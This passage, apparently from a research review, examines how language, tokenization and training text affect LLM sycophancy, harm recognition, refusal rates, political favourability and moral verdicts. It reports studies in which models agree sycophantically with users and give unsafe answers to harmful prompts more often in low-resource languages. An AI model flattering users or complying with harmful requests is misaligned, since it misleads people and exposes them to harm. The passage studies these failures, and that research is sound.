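But the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts are used by only one language. If each script has its own term in the equation, the term for Khmer script fits the Khmer result perfectly, whatever that result is. With a separate term for every family and script, even meaningless labels distributed in the same way would raise the share of variance explained for Mistral 7B by about 0.22 on average, and the actual rise was 0.20. For the other models, the rise was also no larger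 than meaningless labels would be expected to produce, give or take 0.01.

### What Sarvam-M's exception shows

Shah and colleagues base their claim of "causal evidence" on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. They say both models resist agreeing in the low-resource languages, most of which are Indian, because their tokenizers are built to handle Indian scripts efficiently.

This appears to be wrong for Sarvam-M. Sarvam AI, the Indian company that made the model, describes in *Sarvam-M* how it post-trained Mistral Small on English and ten Indian languages. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* identifies the starting point as the base version of Mistral Small 3.1. Sarvam AI tried adding Indian-language tokens to the vocabulary, but lists this as a failed experiment because the model lost much of its knowledge and extensive further training did not restore it. The released model therefore seems to have kept Mistral's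 tokenizer.

That makes Sarvam-M better evidence for post-training than for tokenization. Sarvam AI trained the model on ten Indian languages, including nine of the study's 14 low-resource languages. A chart in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* also shows that Gemma 3 splits Indian languages into fewer tokens than Mistral Small 3.1 does. If fertility were the main cause, Sarvam-M should have been more sycophantic than Gemma 3 in the low-resource languages. Instead, it agreed in 19.5% of cases and Gemma 3 in 26.9%. Sarvam-M is a larger model and also agreed less in high-resource languages, so this comparison cannot rule out some effect of fertility.

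The tenth Indian language is Odia, which Shah and colleagues put in the zero-shot group even though Sarvam AI gave it as large a share of the training examples as Tamil or Bengali. Shravan found no entries for the Odia script in Tekken, the tokenizer Mistral Small uses. On Sarvam AI's own test of conversation quality, graded by a model from 0 to 9, Mistral Small got 3.43 in Odia and Sarvam-M got 7.82. Post-training apparently taught the model to converse well in Odia even though the tokenizer still splits Odia text almost into single bytes.

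A cleaner test would give the same sycophancy prompts to Mistral Small, which has the same tokenizer and pretraining as Sarvam-M. Any difference between the two would then have to come from post-training. The only Mistral model in the study is Mistral 7B, which is older and smaller and has a different tokenizer.

### A score that depends on the tokenizer

The way Shah and colleagues score replies creates a further problem. The study averages the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, which lie closer to zero the likelier the token is:

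score of a reply = total log-probability of its tokens ÷ number of tokens

Averaging keeps long replies from losing just because they are long, but it also makes the result depend on how the tokenizer splits each reply. The invented numbers below show how.

| Reply | Total log-probability | Tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −6 | 6 | −1 |
| Declines | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Declines, same words in more pieces | −4 | 8 | −0.5 |

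The declining reply has the higher total log-probability. The difference is 2 in natural logarithms, which makes declining about seven times as probable as agreeing. But the agreeing reply has the higher average per token, −1 against −2, so the study's method would count this choice as sycophantic. If a tokenizer split the declining reply into eight tokens without changing its total probability, that reply would also have the higher average, and the method would no longer count the choice as sycophantic.

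This happens with real models because the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess from the first. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes a grammar test in which a model chooses between singular and plural verb forms. After the early stages of training, two-token singular forms always had a better per-token average than one-token plural forms. The paper concludes that averaging over tokens overcorrects for length.

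The bias is also large across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using texts with the same meaning. The more tokens a text took, the lower the average loss per token, which made the model look better (rank correlation −0.93). Total loss per sentence had no significant correlation with token count (−0.19).

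In the sycophancy study, this bias could favour either reply, depending on which one the tokenizer splits more. There is some reason to expect it to favour agreement. In one of the published English examples, a user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies", and the agreeing reply repeats both phrases, while the declining reply repeats neither. Models predict repeated words more easily. In a language where each of those words takes eight tokens, copying them adds many easily predicted tokens to the agreeing reply and raises its average. Measured sycophancy could then rise with fertility even if the model's attitude to authoritarian governments did not change.

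*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, argues that dependence on the tokenizer is not a relevant objection when a model ranks the possible answers to one question, because the model and tokenizer are the same for every answer. That is reasonable when the aim is to score a model on a test in one language. Shah and colleagues, however, compare rates across languages that the tokenizer splits very differently, and attribute the differences in those rates to splitting.

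Rescoring the replies would show how much this matters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two alternatives. One divides the total log-probability by the number of bytes instead, which is fair here because both replies to a prompt are in the same script. The other subtracts the reply's log-probability without the prompt, which shows how much more likely the user's opinion made the reply. It would also show whether one reply is more probable in, say, Khmer, regardless of the prompt.

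Wording can matter even when the language and the tokenizer stay the same. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, tested four models for sycophancy on 50 English prompts, their literal Hindi translations, and Hindi versions adapted to Indian culture. Sattigeri attributes the difference between the English and Hindi results to the cultural adaptation. Shah and colleagues used only direct translations and acknowledge that these miss local forms of sycophancy.

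### Recognising harm in different languages

A model has to recognise harm before it can object to it. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models that judged text in 28 languages had difficulty with harm that depends on context, particularly microaggressions and bias. In a hate-speech benchmark the paper cites, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, so recognition can be poor even in a language with a common script.

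Many of these tests use examples translated from English, and translation can remove what makes them harmful. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that harms with several components often change meaning in translation. A model may then miss a harm because the translated text no longer clearly contains it.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark directly in 13 language settings rather than translating it, counting French in France and French in Canada separately. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources and generate about 51,000 safe and unsafe examples. Five models labelled each example, and the team kept only examples on which at least four agreed. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time.

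This benchmark can test whether a model understands local rules, but it is less suited to comparing the same judgement across languages, because both the rules and the examples differ. A lower score in Korean than in Dutch could mean that the Korean rules are harder to apply. All the languages tested also have plenty of text online, so the benchmark provides little evidence about languages with less, such as Khmer or Odia.

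The few direct comparisons show gaps between languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave five to eight in each of five other languages (35 out of 375 in total). If the true English rate were the same as the others, 75 safe answers in a row would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The authors say they cannot separate the effects of translation, errors by the model that labelled the answers, scarce pretraining text and cultural framing.

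The amount of text in each language does not fully explain the gaps. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 11 vision-language models in ten languages. The models were generally safer in English and Norwegian than in Finnish or Japanese, although there is far more Japanese than Norwegian text online. Norwegian is much closer to English in vocabulary and grammar than Finnish or Japanese is, so what a model learns in English may transfer to it more easily. Newer Qwen models did better across languages.

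### From recognising harm to refusing

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. A model may fail to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Researchers can partly distinguish these two possibilities by examining activations, the values inside the network as it processes a request.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models represent refusal in much the same way in the languages where their safety training works. However, their internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated in languages other than English.

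Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a limit to that similarity in a Qwen 2.5 model. Ivanova measured separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The model's representation of refusal in Belarusian was close to its representation in English, but those in the other three languages were clearly different.

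Belarusian and Tajik both use Cyrillic, and each has a close relative with far more text, Russian for Belarusian and Persian for Tajik. Belarusian shares its script and many words with Russian, so the two languages can share tokens. Persian uses the Arabic script, so a Tajik word and its Persian equivalent have no letters in common. If sharing tokens helps a model transfer what it has learned, Belarusian should benefit more, as it seems to here. But Belarusian also has more text and language technology than Tajik, which could produce the same result.

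The information may still be present when separation is low. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They rarely refused harmless requests, even in low-resource languages (9.8%).

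The team then calculated the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages, and used it to give every request a harmfulness score. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The score still worked well in several cases where the model refused few harmful requests. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse.

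This contradicts the strongest version of the word-splitting argument, in which heavy splitting destroys the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A weaker version, in which splitting only reduces the signal, could still be true. But the test is fairly easy, because the harmful requests come from collections of openly dangerous tasks and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions. A model could separate many of them by topic. Subtle harm, such as an insult that depends on local history, could be much harder to detect.

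Ivanova's low separation scores and the high scores found by Aziz and colleagues can both be right, even for Yoruba, which the two studies share. Two groups of points can overlap in most directions and still differ reliably along one. The studies also used different models.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines in more detail one model that handles English and several Indian languages. In its early layers, a simple classifier could identify the language of a request from the activations 99.6% of the time. In the middle layers this fell to 40%, compared with 17% for guessing, which suggests the model represents the languages more similarly there. The harm signal was strongest in those middle layers, and it was about one and a half times as strong in English as in any Indian language. The changes that accompany a refusal came later and were almost unrelated to the harm signal.

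If recognition and refusal are separate steps, a model post-trained mostly in English could recognise harm in Hindi without reliably refusing. Uneven post-training would explain that better than split words losing their meaning. Heavy splitting could still partly explain why the harm signal is weaker outside English, but none of these studies tests that directly. The three models that Aziz and colleagues used have different tokenizers, so their results could show whether the signal for a given language is weaker in the models that split its words more.

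## Experiments that change the languages in the training data

Studies of finished models cannot fully separate the effects of training text from those of the tokenizer and post-training. Researchers can isolate the effect of the text by keeping the tokenizer fixed and changing the languages a model learns from. They either train small models from scratch on different language mixes or train a larger finished model further on chosen text.

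### Forty models and eight added languages

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and the others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All 40 used Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the same architecture and the same training recipe. The text came from BabyBabelLM, a collection of conversations with children, children's books, school material, simple news and film subtitles. The longest runs used about 98 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what each model in the *TokSuite* experiment received.

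The team wanted to know whether a second language changes how a model represents concepts in English. Their example is a wedding dress, which a model might place closer to white or red depending on the other language it has learned.

Vectors from two separately trained models can't be meaningfully compared directly because each model has its own arbitrary coordinates, so the team first aligned each pair of models. Using 3,000 common English words, they found the rotation that brings one model's vectors for those words as close as possible to the other's. The rotation, which may include a reflection, keeps all distances and angles within a model the same, so it doesn't change how the model's concepts relate to one another.

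They then tested 1,000 other English terms that had played no part in the alignment. These cover values and norms, family, religion, law, food, clothing and several other themes. To locate them, the team wrote 50 pairs of opposites, including duty and freedom, honour and shame, obedience and autonomy, and sacred and secular. Each pair defines a direction in the model's space, from one opposite to the other, and every term has a position along it. The main measure compares those positions:

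disagreement on a contrast = average over the 1,000 terms of |position in model A − position in model B|

To allow for chance differences between training runs, the team subtracted the seed variation:

excess = disagreement between the English-only and bilingual models − average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds

Suppose the positions of *inheritance* and the other terms differ by an average of 2.5 units between an English-only model and a bilingual one, and by 2.3 units between two English-only models. Only the extra 0.2 units might be an effect of the second language.

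### How far the second language moves English concepts

A bilingual model must either see half as much English as an English-only model or train for twice as long. The team tested both arrangements, first with the same English documents for both models and then with different ones. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in its other language, so only the length of the English-only run varies in the table. The last column shows the excess divided by the seed variation.

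| What the two models have in common | Steps for the English-only model | Seed variation | Median excess | Excess relative to seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 1,500 | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 1,500 | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 3,000 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 3,000 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

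The excess was above zero for all eight languages in all four comparisons, but it was small. Adding a language typically moved English concepts only 7% to 17% further than changing the random seed did.

The results for individual languages are much less certain. Some of their intervals are wide, and the team trained each bilingual model from only one seed, so a larger shift for one language than another could be chance. The 32 positive results are also not independent, because the same three pairs of English-only models set the baseline for every language at each training length. If those pairs happened to agree unusually well, all the excesses would be too large.

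Longer training is another possible explanation for part of the excess. Seed variation grew from 2.26 to 3.20 as English-only training went from 1,500 steps to 3,000, so models drift further apart the longer they train. In the first two comparisons, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as its partner, but the baseline comes from pairs that both stopped at 1,500 steps. The other two comparisons match training length, but the bilingual model then has half as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither difference is enough alone to explain the excess, since it remains when they match either training length or the amount of English. Longer training could still account for part of the excess in the first two comparisons, and less English could account for part of it in the other two. Comparing an English-only model at 1,500 steps with another at 3,000 would show how much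 the extra training matters.

### Why the middle layers matter

A model starts with a fixed vector for each token, and its layers then compute new vectors from the context. The second language hardly affected the starting vectors. Averaged over the comparisons with shared documents, the excess was 0.014 for the starting vectors and 0.386 for the vectors that the layers compute. It rose to a peak in the middle of the network's 12 layers, then fell towards the end, though not to its starting level. The team fitted a new alignment at each layer and also repeated the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length, and the peak stayed in the middle.

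This suggests that a second language affects English more through later processing than through the vocabulary. All the models used the same tokenizer, so differences in how they split words can't explain the effect.

Experiments with small models indicate that languages share the most features in the middle layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 90% to 20%. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in all five languages. They used a second network to break each model's activity into separate features, then scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near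 the output, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not.

If English and Chinese use many of the same features in the middle layers, training on Chinese could change the English concepts built from those features. That would fit the peak that Mukherjee and colleagues found, although neither team tested the connection. The score also doesn't measure which associations a shared feature has learned. In a model trained on 90% English, a feature for honour could be active in all five languages and still have mostly English associations.

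Harrasse and colleagues found that even their balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments. The model used its first few layers to put the fragments back together before it could process the words' meaning.

### Looking for a cultural pattern

If the norms in a language's text shape a model's values, adding that language to the training data should shift the model towards those norms. For example, adding Chinese might move family terms towards duty if duty to family is more prominent in Chinese text. Mukherjee and colleagues find that the same English concept can move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language. But they use the contrasts as reference lines for comparing models and do not check the movements against surveys of people.

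As a control, the team also tested 100 ordinary physical terms, such as parts of the body, on which cultures should differ much less than on religion or marriage. The average excess for these terms was 0.483, compared with 0.386 for the main list, which makes a cultural explanation harder to support. The second language seems to have rearranged the model's English in general, with no sign of an effect specific to values. The size of the shift also did not clearly follow script or language family.

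The training text may also represent culture poorly. The proportions of subtitles, books and conversation vary by language, so a difference between the Dutch and Persian models could reflect how much of their training text came from film subtitles. Subtitles can also be translated from another language.

The models were too small and too briefly trained to answer questions about moral dilemmas, and the team measured only their internal vectors. The experiment shows that training on a second language can change how a model represents English concepts, but not whether this changes its moral judgments.

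An earlier paper, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), measured something closer to moral verdicts. It compared one multilingual model, XLM-R, with separate models for Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. These older models turn a sentence into a vector and do not write answers, so the team had to derive a moral judgement from the vector. They put verbs with good and bad connotations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction along which the vectors varied most. A sentence's position along that direction was its moral score, from about −1 for very bad to about 1 for very good.

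The table gives two sets of correlations. The first compares the models' scores with people's ratings of the same actions in an online study. The second compares each language's scores with the English scores.

| Language | With human ratings, separate model | With human ratings, multilingual model | With English, separate models | With English, multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
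| Czech | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

German and Chinese scores were closer to English scores in the multilingual model than in the separate models, as we would expect if English influenced them. Arabic scores were no closer, and Czech scores were slightly further away. Those two languages had the least text in XLM-R, at about 5 gigabytes each, while the separate Czech model had 80. The separate models also differed in their tokenizers and sources of text, so this comparison is much less controlled than the one with 40 matched models.

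Some of the differences turned out to be misreadings. XLM-R gave the German phrase *pures Gift* ("pure poison") a clearly positive score of 0.65, while the separate German model gave it −0.61. Hämmerl and colleagues think XLM-R confused the German word with the English *gift*. XLM-R also gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" a score of 0.90, for no obvious reason. A multilingual model can therefore look morally different in German because it confuses a German word with one from another language.

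The team then scored the models on a questionnaire about moral foundations and compared them with people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. None of the models matched the human averages, and the foundations' order of importance also differed. The human samples were mostly highly educated and left-leaning, and in the three Western countries, people varied more within each country than between countries. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that models differ between languages in ways that don't necessarily follow cultural differences. They also found that a version of XLM-R trained on matching translations gave nearly the same scores in every language, which suggests that such training can remove real differences along with errors.

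### State-coordinated text on the Chinese web

Measuring a language's share of the training data reveals little about who wrote the text or what they were allowed to publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined these factors in six connected studies, published in *Nature* as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They measured whether models describe governments more favourably in some languages than in others, and used China as a case study to trace the effect back to the training text.

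*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* first examines the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use for pretraining. The researchers compared these documents with two sources of state-coordinated media: news articles scripted by the state, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Chinese Communist Party. They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated how similar its sequences were to those in the state media. They counted a similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a match.

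About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated material. This is 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents containing certain political keywords, reaching 24% for terms about the party's plenary meetings. Chinese training text about the government therefore contains a much larger share of state-coordinated material than the overall figure suggests.

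A match shows only shared wording, so a state outlet may not have published the page. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary websites. Removing official sites from the training text would still leave many copies.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the team tested whether the models had memorized any of this text. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, but this test can't show how much that text affected their answers.

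### Training Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text

To test the effect directly, the team continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, one each on state-scripted news, other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had another model judge whether its answer was more favourable than the answer from Llama 2 without the extra pretraining.

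The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted news articles gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the extra text had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so, and general Chinese text had the smallest effect.

The comparison between the three versions is more informative than the 80% figure because it shows that the content of the added text contributed to the effect. All three models learned from additional Chinese, so more practice with the language can't explain why scripted news had the largest effect. Two developers who both devote 10% of their training text to Chinese could therefore end up with models that describe the same government differently if they choose different Chinese text.

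Individual answers could also change substantially. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers, reports answers to a question in Chinese about whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes. After 64,000 documents, the answer from the version trained on state-scripted text was no, and it described China's socialist system as a form of democracy. But for most questions the results show only which answer was more favourable, so the 80% figure could include many small differences.

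The researchers caution that text used late in training may influence a model more than the same text mixed into its original pretraining data. The experiment shows that state-scripted news can change a model's answers, but a company that includes 6,400 such articles among billions of documents should not expect an effect of the same size.

English answers also became more favourable, though less than Chinese ones did. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that, among other languages, the effects were largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. The researchers connect this with shared tokens. When two languages write words with the same characters, a model can use the same vectors for both, and what it learns in one may carry over to the other.

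This would mean that the tokenizer helps spread values between languages, even if it isn't biased towards any particular values. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team did not change the tokenizer. Japanese also shares many words with Chinese, and a model could transfer what it has learned through the meanings of those words. Training the same model on the same articles with a tokenizer that gives Chinese and Japanese separate tokens would help show whether the transfer depends on shared tokens or shared meanings.

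### Asking the same political question in Chinese and English

Based on the retraining experiment, the team expected commercial models to describe China more favourably in Chinese too. They asked models the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that a language model could judge each pair in a single language. According to *Model Audit*, a page of the study's companion website, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models in the main analysis, so each also judged its own answers.

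The Chinese answer was usually more favourable. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that this was so in 88.2% of cases for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The team also had nine people compare GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. These raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases, close to the model judge's rate.

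*State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that on questions about other countries, human judges preferred the Chinese answer only 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. If the model were simply more polite in Chinese, its Chinese answers should be more favourable whichever country the question concerned. Elsewhere in the study, Waight and colleagues found an effect for Russia and North Korea similar to the one for China. Chinese state media may describe those governments favourably too, but that is a guess. The pattern also held when the team used questions that real users had typed.

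These comparisons can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Developers might have trained a model to be more careful about China in Chinese, or the model might infer that someone writing in Chinese wants a different answer. The pretraining explanation is plausible because changing the training text in the Llama 2 experiment produced the same kind of result, but that experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in Claude or GPT comes from pretraining text.

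### From China to 37 countries

Waight and colleagues next looked for the same pattern across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They used this threshold so that text in each language would come mainly from one country's media. Spanish would not qualify, because people publish in it under many governments. They asked 6,051 questions about leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's press freedom score.

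*State Media Influences LLM Responses* found that the local-language answer was more often the one favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this happened 75% of the time in countries with the most serious restrictions on the press and 54% of the time in countries with a good level of freedom. The 54% figure suggests that models don't automatically praise a government whenever someone asks in its own language.

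Press freedom is correlated with other factors, though. Turkmen, for example, is spoken in a country with tightly controlled media, but it also has little text online and probably receives little attention in post-training. A model that handles a language badly may give short, bland, less critical answers, which a judge could rate as more favourable. Estonian and Icelandic would be useful comparisons because they are small languages from countries with a free press. If scarcity of text were the main cause, models should favour those governments too. Scarcity is unlikely to explain the gap in Chinese.

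The pattern also suggests that models absorb the norms in a language's published text, which may differ from the norms its speakers hold. Where writers can't criticise the government, a model has few critical texts to learn from, even if many speakers would privately agree with the criticism. A model's answers could then differ from survey results for the population and still accurately reflect its training text.

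### The same tests on newer models

The *Nature* article spent almost a year and a half in review, and its models had largely gone out of use by the time it appeared. The team repeated the work on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. They asked the models 828 political questions about six countries, in both Chinese and English, and used a panel of six models to judge the answers, as *Model Audit* describes. Every model's answers were still more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

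The smallest gap the team discusses is that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable in 59% of comparisons about China. This small gap does not show that the model is neutral. Its English answers were already strongly favourable, and when the team compared models with one another, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. Comparing answers in two languages detects only the part of a model's outlook that changes with the language, so a shift that training text or post-training produced equally in both would not show up.

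The newer results also depend on how the team treated refusals. In the original study, the judge compared refusals with answers, and the refusals usually lost. In the repeat, the team dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining questions may be less sensitive, so the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

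*Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship with press freedom in the newer models. Refusal rates also varied widely, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Learning about a culture and adopting its values

Developers often adapt an English-centred model to another language by continuing its pretraining, much as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tested what continued pretraining adds in Japanese.

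They first estimated the share of each language in several open models' training data by having each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the languages in the output. For Llama 2, whose developers published its language mix, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). The estimates suggest that English made up a much larger share of the models' training data than of Common Crawl. A language's share of the web, which Yoo and colleagues used as a substitute for its share of Qwen3's training data, may therefore overstate how much of that language a model was trained on, at least for languages other than English.

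Continued pretraining in Japanese usually improved knowledge of Japanese culture. Swallow, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B, answered 65.5% of the questions on one quiz correctly, while Llama answered 27.5%. Swallow did slightly worse than Llama on English mathematics problems, scoring 76.8% compared with 78.8%. Another Japanese model, Bakeneko, scored only slightly higher than its base model on the quiz, 51.2% compared with 48.4%, and did worse than its base model on a second test of Japanese knowledge.

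Across the models, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing spent on Japanese text. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese depended more on total computing, whatever the language. Sarashina2.2, a three-billion-parameter model pretrained on a large amount of Japanese, scored 68.2% on the quiz, while a Qwen 2.5 model about ten times its size scored 48.4%. These trends are loose because the models differ in many ways, but they suggest that a larger English-centred model doesn't necessarily learn much more about Japan.

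Takase and Honda measured only knowledge, so their results support the idea that a model can learn customs from Japanese text, but don't test whether it then judges people by them. A model might learn how much money to bring to a Japanese funeral without becoming more critical of a guest who brings none. Researchers could test this by giving Swallow and Llama 3.1 8B the same moral dilemmas, but the two models also had different post-training, which might change their verdicts as much as the Japanese text did.

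Comparing the models as they were before post-training would avoid that problem, provided they already distinguish between kinds of moral concern, which they appear to do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after pretraining alone, models represent all five moral foundations as separate directions, most strongly for authority and most weakly for loyalty. Post-training then changes these directions.

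## Moral verdicts compared across prompt languages

The most direct way to test whether language changes a model's moral verdicts is to translate a dilemma and ask the model again. Researchers have done this with finished models in as many as 107 languages, and the verdicts do change. The reason is much harder to identify, partly because translation can also change a dilemma's meaning.

### Early tests with a known right answer

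In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models the Defining Issues Test, in which respondents judge which considerations matter most in a dilemma. The models scored lower for moral reasoning in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave models four dilemmas in seven languages. The models first chose without guidance. The researchers then added a policy that settled the dilemma, such as putting loyalty to a friend above the norms of scientific publishing, and checked whether the model followed it. GPT-4 followed the policy in 93.3% of cases in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi.

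The second task has a right answer regardless of the model's values, so it is a useful test of competence. If a model often can't apply a stated rule in Hindi, its free choices in Hindi are poor evidence of what it values. The team also split the errors into two kinds. In one, the model keeps its original verdict when the policy requires the opposite, which could reflect a strong leaning. In the other, it abandons an original verdict that the policy supports, which looks more like confusion.

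Agarwal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the differences between languages reflect culture or poor performance. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain how the languages rank, since GPT-4 did no better in Chinese than in Swahili. But with only four dilemmas, one bad machine translation could affect a quarter of a language's score. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones would probably follow the policies better.

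### A questionnaire in eight languages

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used a questionnaire instead of dilemmas. Four models rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements described them, and the ratings gave a score for each of six moral foundations. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages.

Scores varied by language and by model, and the effect of language differed between models. Aksoy concludes that the models don't simply impose English norms on other languages. But in follow-up tests, most differences between English and another language were not statistically significant. Spanish was the main exception. A model that reasons with English concepts could produce similar results.

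Aksoy also compared a Western group of languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Two of the four models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, scored higher in the Western group on all six foundations. This may be because they pick higher numbers in some languages, which is a simpler explanation than stronger moral concern on every foundation. Mistral NeMo's score for care was 3.97 in the Western group and 3.13 in the other, a gap of 0.84 points, but its average across all six foundations was also 0.44 points higher in the Western group. About half of the gap in care could therefore come from how the model uses the scale.

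The 100 repetitions show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same, but not how they would change with different instructions. These instructions were unusual because they banned words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately" and told the models to avoid negative sentences. Aksoy compared the scores with 100 human responses in each of six languages. The two GPT models were generally closer to people than Llama and Mistral were, and the models deviated more from people in Arabic and Japanese than in English. *One Model, Many Morals* also gave models a moral foundations questionnaire, but put the results in an appendix because such answers can be unreliable.

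### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups the car hits. They built their dataset, MultiTP, from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human answers. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 106 other languages with Google Translate, and presented each one with the two groups in both orders.

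The dilemmas measure six preferences. The table's last column gives the average share of cases in which Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, chose the first option.

| Preference | Example of a choice | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Species | People or pets | 87% |
| Number | More lives or fewer | 80% |
| Gender | Women or men | 85% |
| Age | A girl or an elderly woman | 76% |
| Fitness | An athlete or a large person | 70% |
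| Social status | An executive or a homeless person | 66% |

To compare a model with people, Jin and colleagues treat the six shares as coordinates and measure the distance between the two points:

misalignment = √(sum over the six preferences of (model's share − people's share)²)

The score lies between 0 and 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.55 and differed from people mainly on gender. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people at 1.45, which the team attributes largely to the model choosing the same side almost every time. For example, it saved people over pets in every case.

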